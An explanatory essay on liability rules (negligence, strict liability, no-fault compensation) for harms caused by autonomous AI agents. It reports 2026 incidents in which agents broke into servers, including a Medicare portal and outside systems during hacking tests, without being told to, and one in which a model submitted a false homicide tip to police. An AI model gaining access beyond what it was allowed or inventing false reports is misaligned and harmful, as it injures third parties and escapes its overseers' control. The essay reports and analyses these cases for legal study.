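# Strict liability, negligence and no-fault compensation for harms caused by autonomous AI

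## What liability rules do, and why autonomous AI strains them

Liability law determines who pays when one party's activity injures another. This is harder to decide with AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out actions towards a goal without a human approving each step. In 2026, several agents got into strangers' computers without being instructed to. The law could deal with such harm in roughly three ways: the developer (the company that trained the model) could pay only if it was careless, the developer could pay however careful it was, or a fund could pay victims without any inquiry into fault. The choice affects how much developers spend to prevent harm and whether anyone has to answer to the victim afterwards.

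### Torts, damages and the main rules

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue for compensation. The victim, not a prosecutor, brings the claim and usually has to show only that the defendant is more likely than not liable. A defendant who loses pays damages, which is money that goes to the victim rather than the state. Most claims settle before a verdict, for an amount close to what the two sides expect a court to award.

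Damages are meant to compensate victims by putting them, as far as money can, where they would have been without the injury. They also deter, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. A lawsuit also makes somebody answerable, because a named defendant has to respond to the accusation, hand over documents and explain what it did. A measure can serve one of these functions without serving the others. A fine paid to the treasury may deter very well and leave the victim with nothing, and a generous public fund may compensate the victim without anyone explaining what went wrong.

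Under **negligence**, a defendant pays only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The victim has to prove that failure as well as the injury. A company that took reasonable care owes nothing, even if its activity caused the harm. Most American accident claims, including those over car crashes, follow this rule.

Under **strict liability**, a defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. The plaintiff must still prove causation. Courts have traditionally applied the rule to only a few activities, such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals.

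**Product liability** is a manufacturer's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. Lawyers often call it strict because the victim can win without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But the victim must still prove the defect, and when the alleged defect is in the design, that can be a lot like proving carelessness.

**No-fault compensation** pays victims from insurance or a fund without proof of fault, usually in exchange for limits on lawsuits. Under workers' compensation, for example, an American employee hurt on the job generally claims on the employer's insurance and gives up the right to sue the employer.

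### An invented case: the agent and the clinic

In a hypothetical case, a company builds a data-collection service on an AI model that it licenses from the model's developer. A customer asks the service's agent to collect some market data. While doing so, the agent breaks into a clinic's server, though nobody told it to. The break-in costs the clinic $2 million, and a patient whose care depended on the server is injured.

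The company that built the service is the deployer, because it used the model in a product. The customer who set the task is the user. The clinic and the patient are third parties, meaning those harmed by an AI system who had no contract with its developer, deployer or user. They never agreed to any terms of service and had no chance to ask for a safer model or a lower price.

If a human researcher had done the hacking, the clinic could have sued the researcher, who meant to break in, and quite possibly the researcher's employer. Because an AI agent did it, the clinic may face an accountability gap, in which an AI system causes harm and the victim cannot hold any person or company responsible. The gap has four sources.

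The clinic cannot recover damages from the agent itself. The agent is not a legal person (though some scholars have proposed making it one), so the clinic cannot sue it, and it owns nothing that a court could seize. This also weakens any claim that a company is liable for the agent as an employer is for its staff. An employer's liability is derivative, meaning it depends on an employee committing a tort in the course of the job. If an agent cannot commit a tort, then strictly speaking a company cannot be liable on that basis.

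Nobody intended the break-in either. The user wanted market data, the deployer wanted a subscriber and the developer wanted a capable model. Intentional torts, including trespass and fraud, require that somebody meant to do the act, and so do most crimes.

A negligence claim also requires that the harm be of a kind a reasonable person would have foreseen. The developer's engineers could not have predicted that the agent would attack this clinic on this day, but they may well have known that agents sometimes get around access controls. The court's choice between those two descriptions can decide the case, and every published incident makes the broader one easier for the next victim to rely on.

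Finally, several companies contributed to the harm. The developer trained a model that could hack, the deployer connected it to the open web, and the user perhaps wrote a careless instruction. Each can blame the others, sometimes in good faith, and the records that would settle the matter are on their computers, not the clinic's.

None of these four difficulties is new to the law. Courts have dealt with dog bites for centuries, even though a dog has no assets and its owner did not intend the bite. Building-site accidents routinely involve half a dozen firms. The clinic's position is unusual because all four difficulties arise in a single claim.

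### The philosophers' responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. He started from the common view that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. The makers and operators of ordinary machines meet that condition well enough. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who stays within the specification can blame the manufacturer if it behaves differently. A learning machine changes its own behaviour in response to what it encounters, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict that behaviour, even in principle. Blaming them would then be unjust, and the machine itself cannot take the blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines,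 which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility could not bridge.

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), objected that Matthias and his followers take too narrow a view of what holding someone responsible involves. Tigard sees it as a flexible and changing set of practices rather than a single test of knowledge and control. We ask for reasons, expect apologies and demand repairs, often from people who neither chose nor foresaw what happened. Those practices can expand to cover a new technology, as they have expanded before.

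A more practical reply is that the developer may not have controlled the break-in, but it chose to release a system knowing that it could not fully predict the system's behaviour. The question is then whether knowing about a general type of risk is enough for blame. A defender of the gap can answer that nearly everything people make might go wrong, and that blame for a specific injury requires more than knowing that. This answer seems much less persuasive when the developer's own test records show agents breaking into servers.

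The answer matters much less in law, because courts can order a company to pay without finding it morally at fault, as they do under strict liability. Even if Matthias was right about blame, a legislature could close the legal gap by statute, though it would still have to decide whether the benefits justified the drawbacks.

### What happened in 2026

The best-documented incident took place in Australia, where Medicare is the universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute, then got into a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI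 later told Services Australia by email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

The agency knew nothing of this for nearly twelve weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff found the message the following afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. To sue in tort, a victim must know of the injury and have some idea who caused it, and the agency depended on OpenAI for both pieces of information.

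In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its handling of the aftermath, and promised stronger safeguards and help with the country's cyber defences. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. A week later the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee. He said in his opening statement that the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to", as quoted in *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents. The statement is a fairly full apology, but as a legal position it admits that the access happened without admitting that OpenAI intended it.

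Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, and an inquiry would examine the question, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but kept the findings private. The recommendations include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits this type of offence when someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company itself intended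 the bribery, which is presumably the attraction when an AI agent commits the act.

The second incident was stranger but did less harm. In an automated test, Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved homicide, had a police tip form. The model filled it in, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but its instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to the company's account as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

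The Philadelphia police said the tip, dated 18 July, had gone to spam and nobody had investigated it. They also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), alongside other cases in which its models had exploited software flaws or worked around paywalls. It judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each government agency involved, and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

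In both of these incidents one company was developer, deployer and user at once, so there was no doubt about whose agent it was. That was less clear in four break-ins described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which happened during hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and one of its testing partners. A victim who sued would have to work out which of the two was responsible for the misunderstanding. Anthropic's first search, covering about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four break-ins,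 which dated from January and came to light only in August, so for months neither the victim nor the developer knew there were grounds for a claim.

All these cases have led only to apologies, disclosures and plans for new law, which may be proportionate because the harm was small. A $2 million loss and an injured patient would be a proper test of the liability system.

### The American argument over existing law

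In the United States, the incidents fed a dispute about whether the law needs changing. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the Trump administration's view that the threat of lawsuits will make AI companies act responsibly. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and David Sacks, who used to be the White House's AI czar, would rather rely on the liability law already in force than write new rules. Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

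Bessent's sentence, read literally, describes strict liability, which is not the general American rule for software or most other things. The bills now before Congress differ on whether to adopt it.

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, illustrates Weil's warning. Although it is a criminal law, it also lets victims sue for their losses if the case meets one of several thresholds, such as $5,000 of loss within a year, a physical injury or interference with someone's medical care. The clinic would meet all three. But it would first have to show a violation, which for a break-in like this one means showing that somebody intentionally accessed the server without authorisation. The user, the deployer and the developer did not, and the agent is not a legal person. Nor could the clinic sue on the ground that the developer built the model badly, because the statute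 expressly excludes suits for the negligent design of software.

In tort law generally, people intend a result if they know that it is substantially certain to follow from what they do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, the summary of tort law that US judges consult most, advises keeping this test to cases where the defendant knows that a particular victim, or a small group of people in one place, will suffer. Otherwise every car maker would intend the crashes that it can predict from statistics. A company that runs AI agents billions of times may be close to certain that one of them will break in somewhere, but under that advice this knowledge alone would not show intent.

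So the clinic falls back on negligence, which requires no intent. If the clinic can prove that the developer skipped a precaution a reasonable company would have taken, existing law gives it a remedy. This is the strongest point on the side of Bessent and Sacks, and it means that Weil's warning cannot hold for every case. But if the developer did everything a reasonable company would do and the agent broke in anyway, the clinic bears the $2 million itself.

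## How a liability rule changes what a developer spends on safety

Because a developer doesn't have to pay for losses like the clinic's under negligence, it has no financial reason to take more care than a court would demand, or to count those losses when it decides whether to release the agent. The standard economic model of these effects builds on a 1947 case about a barge.

### The Hand formula

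In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a pier in New York harbour shortly after two men from a tug had readjusted the lines. One barge, the Anna C, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

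In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the federal appeals court in New York had to decide whether a barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand put no numbers into this formula. He pointed to the short January days, the wartime traffic and the constant shifting of barges, and held that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours in daylight. The owner was claiming compensation for the sinking, so the finding left it to bear a third of that loss.

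Economists now apply the Hand formula one precaution at a time, comparing the cost of each extra step with the harm it prevents. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test was somewhat different.

An invented example shows why the step-by-step reading matters. A developer is about to release an agent that might cause $100 million of harm to third parties. With no precautions the risk is 10%, so the expected harm (probability times size of loss) is $10 million. Standard precautions cost $3 million and cut the risk to 4%. Heavy precautions cost $7 million in all and cut it to 2%.

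Standard precautions cost $3 million and prevent $6 million of expected harm. Heavy precautions cost $7 million and prevent $8 million, so the additional $4 million prevents only $2 million of harm. A court that considers the additional spending separately will require only the standard precautions, but one that compares heavy precautions with none might conclude that a reasonable developer would take the heavy ones.

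### Why both rules can produce the right care

Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison of the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In a simplified version of his model, a developer spends x on care, p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident, and L is the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. For example, this total might be $10 million with no precautions, $7 million with standard ones and $9 million with heavy ones.

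Under strict liability the developer pays for its precautions and for any harm, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)L. It chooses the standard precautions because they minimize that cost. This assumes the developer is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 4% chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $4 million.

Under negligence, if the court sets the standard at $3 million of precautions, a developer that complies spends $3 million and owes no damages. With no precautions, it would face $10 million in expected damages. Heavy precautions would cost another $4 million and bring it no benefit. So it chooses the standard precautions here too.

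The result holds whenever the court sets the standard at x\*, the level that minimises the total. A developer that meets the standard pays only x\*. One that falls short pays x + p(x)L, which is at least x\* + p(x\*)L and therefore more than x\*.

The two rules thus lead to the same care level, which is the amount a party spends on making a given activity safer. They differ in who bears the remaining $4 million of expected harm. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) treats the allocation of such losses as a separate choice, because whoever bears them has a reason to reduce them.

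### Alignment research that a court cannot see

A court can judge only some of the things a developer can do to make an agent safer. Much spending on alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what its developers and users intend, is hard for outsiders to assess. Suppose that spending $1 million on alignment research, on top of the standard precautions, would cut the risk from 4% to 2.5%. The research would prevent $1.5 million of expected harm, so it is worth funding. But the court cannot observe the research, so it leaves the standard of care at $3 million.

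| Precautions | Cost of care | Risk | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Developer's expected cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Standard | $3m | 4% | $4m | $7m | $3m |
| Standard plus alignment research | $4m | 2.5% | $2.5m | $6.5m | $4m |
| Heavy | $7m | 2% | $2m | $9m | $7m |

Under strict liability the developer pays for the research, because its expected cost falls from $7 million to $6.5 million. Under negligence it does not, because the research would raise its cost from $3 million to $4 million and save it nothing.

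Shavell reached almost exactly this conclusion in 1980, that a firm will do too little research into safety technology under negligence if the standard of care takes no account of it. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, explained why courts overlook some kinds of care. A court may be unable to observe the care, such as how often a driver checks the mirrors. It may not know that a precaution exists, such as a new test for predicting the dangers of blasting. Or it may know too little about costs and benefits to say what the defendant should have done. To apply strict liability, a court that has settled causation needs to know only how much harm occurred. Oliver Wendell Holmes had made a similar argument in 1881, that because a trial can inquire only so far, the safest way to secure care may be to "throw the risk upon the person who decides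 what precautions shall be taken".

Alignment research seems likely to have all three problems. The clinic's lawyers could probably obtain the developer's research budget, but they would have much more trouble proving that an experiment nobody ran would have made the model less likely to break into servers.

Negligence still gives the developer some reason to buy the research if the developer thinks a court might treat its omission as careless. Without the research, the developer would risk paying for the whole accident, an expected $4 million, and it can remove that risk for $1 million. It will buy the research if it puts the chance of being found careless above one in four. So negligence may lead developers to fund a good deal of alignment research that courts only partly understand.

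Strict liability can only make the developer act on its own estimate of what the research would achieve. The figures in the example are invented, and no real developer knows that $1 million will cut a risk from 4% to 2.5%. A developer that underestimates the danger will spend too little on safety under either rule.

The model also assumes that a firm can always fund a precaution that pays for itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) drops that assumption in a model of an AI provider and the downstream companies that pay for access to its technology. Making the provider liable raises safety spending directly, because accidents cost the participants more, and lowers it indirectly, because the participants earn less and have less to invest. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety-related costs. In one case, the provider recovers its liability costs through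 higher access fees, and nobody's safety investment changes.

### The decision to release

A developer also chooses its activity level, which is how much of a risky activity it does, including whether to release a model at all. Shavell uses driving as an example. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care pays nothing for injuries to pedestrians, and so may go for a drive even if the pleasure is worth less than the expected harm. Under strict liability, the driver goes only when the trip is worth more than the damages they can expect to pay.

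If y is the activity level and b(y) the benefit from it, the social goal is to maximise b(y) − yx − yp(x)L. A strictly liable party maximises the same expression. A party that complies with a negligence standard maximises b(y) − yx\*. This omits the expected harm, so the party does too much of the activity.

A liability rule affects a company partly through its prices. In Shavell's example of a competitive taxi market, if firms owe nothing for accidents that happen despite due care, fares leave out the cost of those accidents and passengers take too many rides. An AI company in the same position would charge too little for its agents, and customers would give them too many tasks.

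Suppose the agent in the example would bring in $5 million of revenue. Under negligence, the developer releases the agent, spending $3 million on standard precautions and keeping $2 million. Third parties bear $4 million of expected harm, so the release makes society $2 million worse off. Under strict liability, the cheapest option is standard precautions plus research, which costs the developer $6.5 million. The developer would lose $1.5 million, so it does not release the agent, which is the right decision if nobody else benefits from it.

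Courts do not usually ask whether a driver needed to make the trip. According to Shavell, this is because they would have to decide how many miles a person should drive, or how much an industry should produce, which they are not equipped to do. Some lawyers think a court could still find that releasing a dangerous model is careless in itself, which would narrow the difference between negligence and strict liability.

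Short of that, a court could raise the standard of care. Shavell shows that the best negligence standard is probably higher than the ideal care level, since more expensive care discourages the activity. In the example, if the court required the heavy precautions, complying would cost the developer $7 million. It would do better to buy the standard precautions and the research and accept liability, at an expected total cost of $6.5 million. The developer would then in effect be strictly liable, and it would not release the agent because its revenue would be only $5 million.

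A legislature could also keep negligence and add a tax on the activity, as Shavell notes. A $4 million charge on the release, equal to the expected harm that remains after standard precautions, would keep the developer out of the market. But the charge would encourage alignment research only if it fell when the developer did more of it.

### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

The argument for strict liability so far assumes that the developer's revenue measures everything society gains from the agent. Revenue will often leave out external benefits, which are gains to society that a company produces but cannot charge for. For example, an agent that finds software flaws protects people who have never paid its developer.

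Suppose the agent gives other people $4 million of such benefits. With standard precautions and research, the release is now worth $2.5 million to society (5 + 4 − 6.5). A strictly liable developer would still lose $1.5 million, so it keeps the agent off the market. Under negligence, the developer releases it without the research, and society gains $2 million (5 + 4 − 7). That is $0.5 million less than the best outcome but $2 million more than under strict liability.

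In this example, negligence gives the better result if the external benefits exceed $2 million. If they are below $1.5 million, strict liability correctly prevents the release. Between those amounts, both rules fail, because strict liability prevents a release that would be worthwhile with the research, while negligence allows a release that, without the research, does more harm than good.

Ketan Ramakrishnan's central objections to strict liability for developers in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include the external benefits of AI. He argues that a company that collects only part of the benefit from its activity should not have to bear all of the cost, and that a general-purpose technology is especially likely to benefit people who do not pay for it. *The Domain of Torts* argues that tort law already works this way. It says that when an activity's benefits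 are public, courts apply the Hand formula and impose no liability if those benefits exceed the expected harm and precautions would cost too much.

Ramakrishnan quotes the usual reply from both Shavell and Gabriel Weil: the government should pay for external benefits directly. In the example, a $4 million subsidy would lead a strictly liable developer to release the agent with the research, which is the best available result. The reply is correct in principle, because a subsidy rewards the benefit while the developer still pays for the harm, whereas negligence rewards the benefit indirectly by leaving victims to bear part of the cost.

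Ramakrishnan answers that nobody could calculate the right subsidy for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. A general subsidy would also fail to influence many important decisions. If a user asks for code that could be misused but will probably do some good, a strictly liable developer has a reason to make its model refuse, however much public money it received to develop the model. The same applies to questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Strict liability could also push companies towards business customers and away from the public, because consumer chatbots attract more users with mental health problems and so carry more legal risk.

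I think this is the most persuasive part of the objection, because the $5 million example treats release as a single yes-or-no choice, while a real developer makes thousands of smaller ones. But it isn't decisive. Ramakrishnan concedes that fear of mistaken verdicts gives developers some of the same reasons to refuse under negligence, although judges can dismiss weak cases early.

Developers also don't pay for some of the harms they cause, such as those too small or too widely spread for anyone to sue over. These harms offset the benefits developers cannot charge for. Nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger for AI agents in general.

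### When courts make mistakes

Both rules depend on courts, which make mistakes. Under negligence, the most important mistakes concern the standard of care. "Reasonable care" is vague, and a developer has to choose its precautions before it knows how a court will interpret the phrase. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that this uncertainty pushes defendants both toward more care and toward less.

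It can lead to too little care, because a careless defendant may not have to pay. If the developer in the example takes no precautions and has only a one in four chance of paying, its expected damages are $2.5 million. That is less than the $3 million cost of the standard precautions, so it takes none.

Uncertainty can also lead to too much care, because each extra precaution improves the odds of owing nothing. Suppose the developer takes the standard precautions but thinks a court would still find it negligent half the time. Its expected cost is $3 million for care plus $2 million in damages, or $5 million. An outside audit costs another $1 million and barely reduces the risk, from 4% to 3.8%, but it impresses judges and cuts the chance of being found negligent to 20%. The developer's expected cost falls to $4.76 million, so it buys the audit, although the $1 million audit prevents only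 $0.2 million of expected harm. AI companies may likewise spend money on precautions that look good in court instead of those that make the model safer.

Calfee and Craswell found that defendants may take too much or too little care even when courts are as likely to set the standard too high as too low. Too much care is more likely when a lot of harm is still expected at the ideal level of care, because defendants then gain more by escaping liability. Risk aversion pushes them further toward too much care.

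The push towards too much care also depends on a negligent defendant paying for the whole accident. If the defendant pays only for the extra harm its carelessness caused, falling slightly short of the required care costs it very little, and uncertainty leads to too little care rather than too much.

Strict liability avoids disputes over the standard of care, but it depends more than negligence does on courts setting damages accurately. Random errors do little harm, because a risk-neutral developer cares only about the average award. Consistently setting damages too low is more serious, and it is quite plausible for AI harms, since American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

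In the example, a strictly liable developer stops buying the research if it expects to pay less than about $67 million in damages for the $100 million harm, and drops the standard precautions too if it expects to pay less than $50 million. Under negligence, it keeps the standard precautions until expected damages fall below $30 million, because taking them frees it from all liability. Strict liability does better on hidden care, but in this example it can do worse on ordinary care. If expected damages are $40 million, the strictly liable developer releases the agent with no precautions, while the developer under negligence releases it with the standard ones.

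If courts set damages too high, at $200 million, the strictly liable developer would still choose the standard precautions plus research, but it would hold back a product with $8 million of revenue that was worth releasing. Under negligence, excessive awards don't affect a compliant developer's decisions because it never has to pay them.

### When victims can also take care

The clinic could also have helped prevent or limit the loss by updating its server's software, keeping backups or storing less patient data online. If the developer paid for every loss regardless of what the clinic did, the clinic would have less reason to take these precautions.

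The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to victims who failed to take reasonable care, though many courts now reduce the award instead. With this defence, strict liability gives the clinic a reason to take the precautions a court would expect of it. But a careful clinic recovers everything, so it has no reason to limit its own activity, such as how much it puts online. Under negligence, the clinic bears the losses that occur even when the developer takes reasonable care, so it takes care and limits its exposure, but the developer releases too much.

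Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the victim's losses can lead both the developer and the clinic to choose the right activity level, because each would have to bear the whole loss. Courts and legislatures therefore have to decide whose activity it is more important to limit. This may explain why courts apply strict liability to keeping wild animals, since the owner is doing something unusual and dangerous while the neighbours are merely going about their lives.

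By that reasoning, strict liability suits the clinic's case fairly well, because running a server is now an ordinary part of medicine. The argument is weaker where victims control most of the risk, as they may in cybersecurity. A court can check whether the clinic installed an important update, but it will find the details of the clinic's security as hard to judge as alignment research.

The choice of rule matters less when the victims are customers who know how dangerous each seller's product is. They consider the danger when deciding what to pay, so sellers take care even without liability. In Shavell's example of restaurants and food poisoning, if diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for it, and liability becomes useful again. Third parties buy nothing from the developer, so the market does not protect them in this way.

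### The facts that decide between the rules

Policy partly determines how much of a developer's care courts can observe. If a law required developers to keep records that let a court judge the $1 million research programme, the court could raise the standard of care to $4 million. Negligence would then produce the same care as strict liability. However, under negligence the developer would still release an agent with $5 million of revenue, and third parties would bear $2.5 million of expected harm.

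External benefits vary by product, so a single liability rule for all AI will probably be wrong for some products. The case for a negligence rule is strong for a medical system that catches diseases doctors miss, because the system may be worth far more to the public than its developer can charge. The case is weaker for an agent whose buyers receive nearly all the benefit while strangers bear the risk.

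The model also assumes that defendants can pay. A developer with only $40 million to lose behaves as if damages could never exceed $40 million. In the example, that developer would take no precautions under strict liability and standard precautions under negligence. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether society should rely on liability or on safety regulation, including the injurer's inability to pay and the chance that the injurer will never be sued.

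That chance depends on whether victims can prove causation, and Shavell's 1980 model assumes they can. If third parties could trace the $100 million harm to the developer only 40% of the time, its expected damages would again be $40 million, and it would take no precautions under strict liability.

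## Negligence: paying only when the developer was careless

The economic model assumes that a careless developer pays. In a lawsuit, the developer pays only if the victim proves that it had a duty to take care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. Ramakrishnan points out that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today, so most victims of AI agents will have to sue for negligence.

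### Duty and damage

A company has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. This duty covers the patient in the clinic example, even though the patient never dealt with the developer.

The clinic would find it harder to recover its $2 million, because most of that consists of cancelled appointments, overtime and investigators' fees. Courts seldom allow a negligence claim for purely economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The US Supreme Court denied the charterer's claim because the propeller belonged to somebody else. In 2019 California's highest court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas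 leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents out for months. One accident can cost many people money, and judges worry that they would have no obvious place to limit liability.

The clinic's best answer is that it owns the server. If the court accepts that the agent damaged the server, the clinic can claim the lost income as a consequence of property damage. But an agent can copy or scramble files and leave the machine working. American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether lost data is damaged property.

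Negligence claims over most of the 2026 incidents would also fail because claimants must show actual harm. The agent in the Medicare portal read some program files and created one. Under American rules, Services Australia could claim little more than the cost of its investigation, which is a purely economic loss.

Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black-hole" problem. Suppose a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer. A human salesman would have to repay the money, because fraud is an intentional tort that covers financial loss. But the agent cannot commit a tort, the developer intended no fraud, and negligence law does not cover the customer's financial loss. The same problem arises when a chatbot draws a child into sexual conversation, because courts are nearly as reluctant to award negligence damages for emotional injury.

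His first reform would widen the duty by requiring developers to take care not to release an agent that does things that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did them. The victim would still have to prove carelessness, but could recover for economic and emotional harm. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar comparison at a Senate hearing about the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the published reports would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee", as Johnson reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026).

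The reform should not alarm judges too much. Fraud, theft and hacking have identifiable victims, so the wider duty would not allow claims from every business that lost a sale. The duty works less well for acts that are wrong only because of the person's state of mind. In the four break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation. A human tester who honestly believed the same thing would probably have committed no crime, so the wider duty might not help the companies whose systems Claude entered.

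### Naming a precaution

To prove breach, a claimant usually has to name something the developer should have done. Arguing that the developer should have aligned the model is not enough, because nobody knows how to train a model that never breaks a rule.

Containment reduces that difficulty, because developers can rely on it in large part to keep an agent out of strangers' servers. A developer can restrict an agent to an approved list of addresses, run a second program that watches its commands and stops it when it tries to exploit a flaw, and test for break-ins before release. None of these steps requires explaining why the model behaves as it does. Ramakrishnan draws a comparison with other negligence cases, in which courts judge a car maker by its policies, release decisions and accident rates, and an employer by how it trained its staff, without having to explain how the human brain works.

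A developer can be negligent even if it took as much care as its competitors. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast after missing forecasts that a working radio would have picked up. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible device.

But radios were cheap and everyone knew that they worked, whereas a training method that has succeeded in one published experiment is still unproven. The clinic's expert will say that the method would have made the agent safer, the developer's expert will say that it might have taught the agent to hide what it was doing, and both may be right about some models. The claimant is therefore better off basing the case on a better-established precaution, such as a firewall.

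Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, says that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could plead that it did not know they were capable of it. Kajunju was discussing the knowledge required for a criminal charge, but the point fits negligence better, because foreseeability there depends only on what the developer should have expected.

### When the accident is the evidence

Sometimes the victim does not have to name a precaution that the defendant failed to take. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an upper floor of a Liverpool warehouse onto a man walking below. He could not say what anyone inside had done wrong, so the trial judge dismissed his claim. A higher court reinstated it, because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless, and the flour dealer was in a much better position to explain what had happened.

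Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In its usual American form, the jury may, but need not, infer negligence if that kind of accident ordinarily happens because somebody was careless and the defendant is probably responsible. This lets the claimant reach a jury when the judge would otherwise dismiss the case for lack of evidence.

The inference can apply even after the object has left the defendant's hands. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand some time after delivery. California's highest court allowed the inference because the evidence suggested nobody had mishandled the bottle since it left the bottler. A developer that has licensed its model to a deployer is in a similar position, although deployers often change a model far more than a restaurant changes a bottle.

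Ramakrishnan's second reform builds on these cases. Under a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to the jury without further proof of breach. To identify a malfunction, he suggests that a court could ask whether the behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it, whether it violated clear expectations of safety, or whether it went against the developer's specific intentions for the model. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

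He doesn't think victims of such behaviour would otherwise lose, because with enough time and money they would probably find evidence of carelessness in the developer's files. But the search is expensive and uncertain, which lowers the settlement a victim can expect and may put some off suing.

The doctrine would leave ordinary mistakes to negligence law. Ramakrishnan hopes this would preserve the external benefits that he says strict liability suppresses. If a medical chatbot invents a plainly false fact and the patient dies, the family could rely on the malfunction. If it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, the family would have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts could also protect a valuable activity by ruling that no duty of care exists. California's highest court did this in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), refusing to hold employers liable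 to workers' families for COVID-19 infections brought home from the job, partly because of the burden liability would place on the community.

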